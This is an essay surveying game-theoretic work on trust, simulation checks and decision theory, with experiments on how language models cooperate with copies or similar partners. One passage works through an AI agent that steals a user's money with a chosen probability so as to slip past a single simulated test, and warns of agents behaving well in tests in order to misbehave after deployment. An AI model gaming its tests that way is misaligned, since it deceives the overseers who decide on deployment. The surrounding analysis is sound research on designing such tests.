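The 2023 paper assumes that a simulation shows what the AI will do, even if the AI decides at random. This assumption fails if the AI uses randomness that the simulator can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyses checks that reveal only the probabilities of the AI's possible actions.

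In their version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. His robot then either cooperates, in which case each gains $20,000, or keeps her money. A check costs $2,000. The arrangement falls apart as follows:

1. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after a check.
2. He can keep lowering the probability until it reaches 83.3%, where trusting the robot is worth nothing to her on average. She will still trust it, because she can't get the $2,000 back.
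3. Alice can foresee this. A check would cost her $2,000 and lead only to a loan that is worth nothing to her, so she doesn't check, and without checks she walks away.

In the running trust game, you could lower your probability of cooperating to as low as 1/3. The researchers prove that such checks can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the inspected player sees the other's move before acting and avoids responses that leave both worse off than necessary.

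These checks become useful again if Alice can lend on safer terms, which we'll call partial trust, and the robot can't tell which terms she chose. Suppose partial trust brings Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it doesn't. If a check shows that the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, she now prefers partial trust to full trust. Bob earns more from full trust, so he keeps the robot's probability of cooperating at 88.2%, where the loan is worth about $5,900 to her.

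Bob must also sometimes submit a robot that always defects, or Alice would have no reason to check. When a check costs $2,000, he does this 8% of the time. She checks 31% of the time and otherwise offers partial trust. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues find two other cases where checking the probabilities helps. In the first, the players must agree on a joint project before they can trust each other with it, and they prefer different projects. Bob usually picks Alice's favourite but sometimes his own, so she can learn something useful by checking. The second is the password case, where a founder generates her password at random. A partner who can see only the probabilities can't learn the password, so the weaker check leaves the business intact, while the stronger one would destroy it.

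A single trial run is less informative still, because it shows neither the agent's probability of choosing each action nor what the agent will do next time. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an AI agent gets a payoff of 1 for investing a user's money and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation that it can't distinguish from reality, and the agent gets nothing if it steals there. The agent does best by stealing with probability 1/4, which gives it an average payoff of 9/8.

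More trials help. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes testers who may run several and who deploy the agent only if it behaves in all of them. If the agent above had to pass two trials and stole with probability s, it would get

(1 − s)²(1 + 2s) = 1 − 3s² + 2s³,

which is highest when s is 0. Two trials are therefore enough to make it honest, provided that it can't remember the first during the second. The paper also warns about tests with more than one scenario, since an agent might behave in one of them in the hope of misbehaving in another after deployment.

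### Choosing to be checked

Bobble volunteered for inspection and earned $25,000 on average instead of nothing. An agent whose only problem is that others don't trust it should generally volunteer too. The founder with the password should refuse, because the inspection would reveal more than her trustworthiness.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents with both problems. In their main example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. The first offers a split, and if the second rejects it, they fight for the whole territory. Only the second country knows how strong its army is. Suppose a weak army would win 30% of the time and a strong one 70%, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the first country thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong. Either type would accept an offer of 0.6, which would leave the first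 country with 0.4. The first country does better by offering 0.2, which only a weak country would accept, because it then gets 0.44 on average. A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects the offer and they go to war.

A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and the first country would then offer it 0.6. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences. The first country won't attack while it has to guess which of two locations is the weak point, but it would attack if it knew. The strong country would then end up with 0.6 minus the damage from the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

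The solution is for the second country to admit inspectors only if the first has bound itself not to exploit the weak point and to offer a share equal to the second country's chance of winning. If the second country is strong, it then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.46 on average instead of 0.44. A weak country couldn't get the larger share by pretending to be strong, because the inspectors would see that it was weak.

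Conditions aren't always necessary. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out that a strong country would prove its strength if it could do so without revealing the weak point. Others could then infer that any country that stayed silent was weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to disclose their private information conditionally can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. Each agent shares its information with those that have adopted the agreed policy, but withholds it from any others and punishes them. DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt the grounded simulator to disclose conditionally. With a small probability the program discloses without checking, and otherwise it first checks whether the other programs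 disclose and cooperate. If that probability is 1%, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by cheating.

It is hard for an agent to prove its conditions without revealing its private information, because the source code it hands over may contain both. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the policy and the private information in separate modules, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed computer where they read each other in full and report only what the agreed policies allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the computer deletes its contents. They acknowledge that both ideas require far more mutual transparency than institutions and AI systems had in 2023. Two neural networks that different developers trained separately might not understand each other's commitments at all.

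### Information that removes the reason to cooperate

A check can be dangerous because of what the other side might do with the information. When cooperation depends on similarity, the information can also harm the agent who receives it, because a follower of EDT defects once she knows her twin's move. If somebody offers both twins an accurate forecast of each other's moves, her twin will probably respond to the offer as she does, so if she accepts, both will probably defect. She should therefore refuse even a free forecast unless she can commit to cooperating first.

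Alice might instead get evidence about the strength of the link, such as whether Bob uses an algorithm like hers, without learning what that algorithm will output. Finnveden asks when a follower of EDT should give up something to get such evidence. He again assumes that nobody predicts anybody, so Bob won't know that Alice looked and can't respond to it.

In one worked example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can press a button that shows whether the strength of the link between them is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 if the link is 0.5, and 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.70 if it is 0.1. Let p be the chance that the link is 0.5. Always paying is then worth 0.5p − 0.7(1 − p), while pressing the button and paying only if the link is 0.5 is worth 0.5p minus the price of pressing.

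| Chance that the link is 0.5 | Always pay | Press, then pay if the link is 0.5 (before the price) | Most that pressing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 50% | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 80% | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |
| 90% | $0.38 | $0.45 | $0.07 |

Pressing is worth the most, about $0.29, when p is 58% and Alice would otherwise be undecided. If she is uncertain and the answer could change her decision, pressing is worthwhile at a low enough price.

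When links run in only one direction, it is easy to investigate the wrong one. Finnveden returns to Alice, Bob and Carol, where Alice's choice is linked to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's and Carol's to Alice's. Each link is now equally likely to be perfect or absent, and for $0.10 a player can find out which. All three choose a complete policy in advance. Alice's best plan without evidence is still to send money to Carol, which is worth $0.50. She could first investigate one of two links:

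- If she pays only when she is linked to Bob, Bob will probably follow the same policy and pay only when he is linked to Carol. Alice saves half her payments but loses half her income, and her plan is worth $0.15.
- If she pays only when Carol is linked to her, Bob will probably pay only when Alice is linked to him. Those are the only cases in which her choice had any bearing on his, so she loses no income, and her plan is worth $0.90.

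So Alice should find out who is linked to her rather than whom she is linked to. Finnveden calls this "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it, though he is reassured that the symmetrical case agrees with common sense. The conclusion also depends heavily on his assumption. In Newcomb's problem, where somebody does predict you, you would presumably want to know how good the predictor is.

Under the same assumption, Finnveden argues that Alice can safely use any evidence about the links that isn't a consequence of her own choice. Such evidence may make a link look stronger or weaker, but it doesn't change the link's expected strength. She should be wary, though, of learning too much about her bargaining position before she has committed. She may lose her reason to take part in a deal that looked good beforehand, like the strawberry lover once the machines turn out to make vanilla.

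### Choosing between prediction and checking

| Situation | Better method | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is out of reach | prediction | Cooperate if the estimated link exceeds the threshold. |
| The partner reasons as you do, and you follow EDT | prediction | Avoid learning its move before you have committed yourself. |
| The partner acts after you, and a check shows its actual move | checking | Check at random, often enough to deter betrayal. |
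| A check shows only the partner's probabilities | usually prediction | Check if you can vary how much you trust it, or if you must also agree on a project. |
| A check would expose the partner's secrets | prediction, or checking under agreed limits | Bind yourself not to exploit what you learn. |
| You don't know how strong the link is | both | Pay for evidence about how the partner reasons, then predict its move. |
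| You can estimate how often partners of this kind betray | both | Check when the loss you expect to avoid exceeds the price. |

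## Test whether language models cooperate in this way

Language models are unusually well suited to experiments on these questions because a researcher can have the same model play both sides, repeat the experiment as often as she likes and change a single word of the instructions. But when a model cooperates, the reason isn't obvious. It may tend to cooperate with any partner whose choice is linked to its own, it may have correctly predicted that this partner would cooperate in return, or it may just cooperate more whenever the word "similar" appears. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the link and the wording independently, and compare the model's predictions with what the partner does.

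### Single games with no link

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned in writing first. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but apparently not out of goodwill. In some runs it recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

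The instruction to maximise points probably explains part of this. It also makes the result a useful baseline, because any cooperation that appears when the experimenter adds a link can't come from a general habit of being nice.

Repeated games are a worse baseline. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time in the dilemma and Google's 8 to 57%. Some models defected from the start, some defected only in the tenth round, and some cooperated to the end. The last group gave up points when nobody could punish them any more, but they may only have been reciprocating cooperation from the first nine rounds.

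### Similarity scores from 0 to 100%

Kundu and colleagues added a link between the players to the single game and varied its strength. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to their own, meaning similar in how the two reasoned about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that both agents were independently maximising their own points and had both seen the similarity score. They sampled each decision ten times. In their game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so cooperation under their similarity equilibrium requires a score above 50%, compared with 33% for the payoffs in the running example.

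| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | from none to full, in a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | from none to full, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | from none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 70% at a score of 80%, then down to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | mixed at every score, rising slowly |

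The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. That range fits both ways of reading the score. Cooperation is worthwhile above 50% if the score is the chance that the other player copies my move, but only above 75% if it is how often our moves agree.

Kundu and colleagues then raised the benefit of cooperation, which helps to tell the readings apart. When cooperating gave the other player 5 or 10 instead of 2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores of only 10 to 30%. The thresholds are 20% and 10% on the copying reading, and 60% and 55% on the agreement reading, so these three models can't have been using the agreement reading consistently. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the theory, and with the most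 reasoning it switched abruptly near 50%.

This is the best evidence that some models respond to the link itself, and do so for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every score, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. (Written reasoning is only partial evidence of why a model chose as it did.)

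Two of the three models that never switched to full cooperation gave the kind of reasons two-boxers give. GPT 5.4 mini compared its payoffs for each move the other player might make, found that defecting was better in both cases, and concluded that a player who reasoned identically would defect too. In one sample at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. In another, it argued that two rational players would both see that defection dominates. At 100% it always defected. So if a model has already decided that good reasoning leads to defection, a higher score can make it more confident that its partner will defect.

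### Wording and random noise

Other results suggest that the models' grasp of the link is shallow. When Kundu and colleagues wrote "30% different" instead of "70% similar", Gemini behaved much as before, but Gemma defected unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that somebody had computed a score and that it wasn't available.

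A model can also misinterpret a similarity score of zero. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. At a similarity of 0%, Gemma always went straight, apparently because it expected a completely different player to swerve. A score of 0% should mean that the choices are independent, not opposite. Two Gemmas with the same information would both go straight and crash.

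In the most revealing test, the prompt explained where the score came from. Some scores came from moral dilemmas or exam questions, and others from dice or coins. In the coin version, an outside process tossed a coin many times for each agent and ignored anything the agent wrote. The score was the share of tosses that matched, which contains no information about how either agent decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the scores as noise, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was perfect. Kundu and colleagues compare this to people being more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

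A model can therefore respond correctly to a change in payoffs without checking whether the score means anything. Someone could exploit Gemini or Claude just by announcing a high score. It isn't clear how far this applies to stronger models, because Kundu and colleagues chose fairly inexpensive models and mostly ran them at a low reasoning setting.

Details that should be irrelevant also affect cooperation in repeated games. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that when no payoff exceeded 1, all five models it tested cooperated more when asked to play a selfish character than when asked to play a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when playing the cooperative character. A model may also guess what the experimenter wants. In a sample from a different experiment, Kimi K2.6 supported its decision to cooperate by noting that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit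 this cooperation when the opponent is a copy".

### Scores measured from behaviour

For similarity to be of practical use, somebody has to measure it. Kundu and colleagues gave five of the models 150 questions from each of four existing tests and calculated how often each pair gave the same answers. They also had the models judge their similarity to one another by reading the other model's answers and explanations. Then each pair played the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing only the resulting score. An average payoff of 1 means that everybody defected, and 2 means that everybody cooperated:

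| Source of the score | Payoff with the measured agreement rate | Payoff with the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Agreement on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to a lot of cooperation, while agreement on the Newcomb-like problems, which are closest to the decision at hand, led to much less. On the exam, the models gave such different answers that they nearly always defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they found one another similar even on the exam. These judgements depended much more on the model judging than on the model being judged, so they measure the partner poorly.

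The highest average, 1.80, came from judgements based only on explanations of the personality answers. Counting games between copies, the average would also be exactly 1.80 if GPT 5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated, with GPT 5.4 mini averaging 2.6 and each of the others 1.6. Every pair had a similarity of at least 62% on every measure except the measured agreement on exam questions. But if GPT 5.4 mini defects whatever the score, its choice isn't linked to the other models' choices. Agreement on a questionnaire is therefore different from d, and a model that treats them as the same can be exploited.

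*CoopEval* tested other ways of bringing about cooperation. In two of them, the models proposed and voted on either a contract with payments or a mediator that would play on behalf of anyone who delegated to it. In the others, they met the same partner repeatedly or saw the record of a new one. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each method achieved across the four dilemmas, first in an even mixture of models and then after simulated selection in favour of the models that earned most:

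| Method | Even mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Partner's record, plus the records of its past partners | 23% | not measured |
| None | 7% | 2% |

By the same measure, agreement on moral dilemmas and personality questions reached about 72%, just above mediators, and the models' own judgements reached between 40 and 80%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and the similarity scores were for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, one of the games in which models cooperated most easily in *CoopEval*.

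A more important difference is that contracts, mediators and repeated play allow models to respond to a defector, so selection favours cooperation. A fixed similarity score doesn't change when the partner defects. In the example with an average of 1.80, selection would favour GPT 5.4 mini, and cooperation would decline as that model spread.

The two methods that used records are the closest to prediction, because the model has to infer from evidence what a stranger will do. They were also the least effective, and more evidence made them less effective still. When models saw only a record, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

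### Shared reasoning or shared identity

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested whether models favour their own copies as people favour relatives, without considering how the copy will decide. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, they varied whether the partner was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger who would reach the same conclusion as with a copy that would, so their apparent self-recognition was an inference that their choices were correlated.

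This is what both EDT and superrationality require, and it rules out simple loyalty to one's own kind as the explanation. But in this experiment, as in the one with similarity scores, the prompt stated the correlation, whereas a deployed model would usually have to discover it. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so two models with the same instructions may be less alike than their owners suppose.

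### Inferring similarity from past play

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had models work out for themselves how similar they were to their partners. According to Kundu and colleagues, each model saw either the full history of its games with its partner or a record of how both had played against the same background players. Meulemans and colleagues report that models which planned optimally settled into stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

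Their explanation builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A language model predicts text, including its own future output, so it predicts its own actions in the same way as everyone else's. Meulemans and colleagues describe an "embedded" agent that is uncertain about its own decision procedure. If such an agent finds itself leaning towards cooperation, it learns something about its own procedure, and therefore about any partner whose procedure seems to be the same. This would also answer the tickle defence, which assumes that an agent knows its own motives before it decides.

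A simple calculation shows how such an inference could work. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance that you use exactly my procedure and a 90% chance that our choices are independent. The link d is then 0.1, which is too weak for the running payoffs. If we each cooperate half the time, every matching move doubles the odds that you share my procedure, and three matches in a row raise d to 0.47. If we each defect nine times out of ten, a joint defection is weak evidence, and it takes 15 of them to raise d above 1/3, whereas a single joint cooperation would raise it to 0.53.

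Histories of direct play are harder to interpret than records of how each of us played against the same background players. In direct play, your moves may match mine because you copy what I did in the last round, not because we reason alike, and you may stop copying me once the game is about to end. Records of play against background players avoid this problem because neither of us was responding to the other.

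### Whether models can predict a partner

All these experiments concern the similarity route. None of them pairs a model with a partner that predicts its move and chooses accordingly, as Newcomb's predictor does. Evidence about the prediction route comes from other studies and is much more limited.

Models can often predict what a simple program will do from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. So it was following the program's logic rather than recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs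 that acted at random.

An accuracy of 88% is well above the two-thirds that the running payoffs require, but the task was easier than mutual prediction because the opponent's behaviour was fixed in advance and the programs did not need to predict anybody. In mutual prediction, the partner acts on its own forecast of the model, which brings back the regress that grounded simulation and Löb's theorem were meant to stop.

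Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to that situation by having the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other. Over ten stages, each player could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous code. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The honest players relied mainly on countermeasures and were the main users of direct imitation. Only the deceptive players used feints, yet they did not do substantially better than their opponents. This is encouraging for direct verification, but it doesn't show what the players would have done if they couldn't read each other's code.

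*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal action. A commenter on a separate study, which used GPT-5 as its main example, thought the results showed a tendency towards superrational reasoning, but that cooperation between *different* models also requires other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that merely expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that doesn't, and lose. The commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. The objection is consistent with the results with measured scores, where a model's willingness to cooperate did not help it identify the partner that always defected.

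Two other findings bear on what a distant partner could work out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on games in which players must settle on the same answer without communicating, and found them remarkably good at it. This ability would help partners choose the terms of a trade, but the models may find the same answers obvious because they were trained on much the same text, which agents from another world would not share. Za and colleagues could forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios after seeing it in only five to ten. On average, their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.51), rising to 70% in the most predictable cases.

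Forecasts like these don't establish a link, because a forecast based on general habits stays the same when the model departs from them. A test of the prediction route would need a forecast that depends on the decision the model is about to make. This is easy to arrange with language models. A researcher can run the model many times on Newcomb's problem, fill the opaque box according to how often it takes one box, and then have it choose for points. She could also add errors to the forecast to find out whether the model stops cooperating at the right accuracy.

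### What models think of the decision theories

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench, to measure how well models reason about these problems and which decision theory they favour. One question that tests reasoning asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Another tests which theory a model favours by asking what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, where one copy chooses first but the other doesn't see its choice.

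They found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The latest models often prefer a policy-based theory when they are free to name one. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 answers out of 100.

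These views don't conflict with the defection in *CoopEval*, because those models had no reason to think their partner's choice was linked to theirs. But a stated preference for FDT is weak evidence of how a model will act. A model may have learned the opinion from people who write about decision theory and its behavior from something else. Commenters on the Kimi study asked for a test of what the strongest models do in such situations, to compare with what they say.

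### How training can teach a model to defect against its copy

The Kimi study concerns where a model's views come from. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 on 32 descriptions of a dilemma against a copy of itself, such as two stallholders who must each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. As in Kundu and colleagues' game, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2. The model wrote 16 answers to each description, and each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made the model more likely to repeat answers with above-average grades.

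Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate:

1. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is 7/15, or 0.47.
2. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its grade is 24/15, or 1.6.
3. The average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely.
4. In the next round fewer answers cooperate, but a defecting answer still gets 1.13 more than a cooperating one, and the pressure continues until every answer defects.

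The average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so the model's results get steadily worse. One commenter reported that the average fell from 0.95 to 0.001 during training and thought the algorithm was badly broken. Others replied that it was working as expected from the theory. All 16 answers come from the same model, so its general tendency to cooperate raises all their grades together and drops out when training compares them with the average. This leaves only the effect of each answer's own move with the others held fixed, which is the comparison used in CDT.

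A commenter explained why the same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the model takes one box with probability p, and its reward is 10p if it takes both boxes and 10p - 1 if it takes one. All the answers in a group share the same p, so those that take both boxes always get 1 more. Training therefore lowers p, although the model would get 9 if it always took one box and nothing if it never did. The model doesn't learn to take one box, even with a perfect predictor, if training credits each answer only with what that answer caused.

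Bell and colleagues had already studied how reinforcement learning leads to such behaviour. The new finding was that it also changed Kimi's opinions on abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi called it irrational to cooperate with a twin in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But the new opinion did not appear when the wording changed slightly: asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi still answered no every time.

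The researchers made the effect as easy to produce as they could, and they don't expect developers to train models on anything that close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. One person who helped develop DTBench saw newer models' trend away from CDT as a sign that companies were not yet doing much training of the relevant kind.

Other training methods would instead favour cooperation. One grades each pair of answers by its joint payoff, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Another makes small random changes to the model and has each altered version play against a copy of itself. Versions that cooperate then get better results and are more likely to be kept.

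Companies have a commercial reason to use such methods, since they want copies of their models to work well together. One commenter thought this would probably produce only an agent that follows CDT but has committed itself to cooperating where its developer benefits. Such an agent would have no reason to cooperate with distant strangers. Another replied that a model trained to cooperate with its copies would probably also start to favour the theories that recommend cooperation, by the same process that moved Kimi towards CDT. The Kimi result gives the second view some support, because training in one narrow game changed the model's general opinions, but nobody has yet tested whether training a model to cooperate moves it away from CDT.
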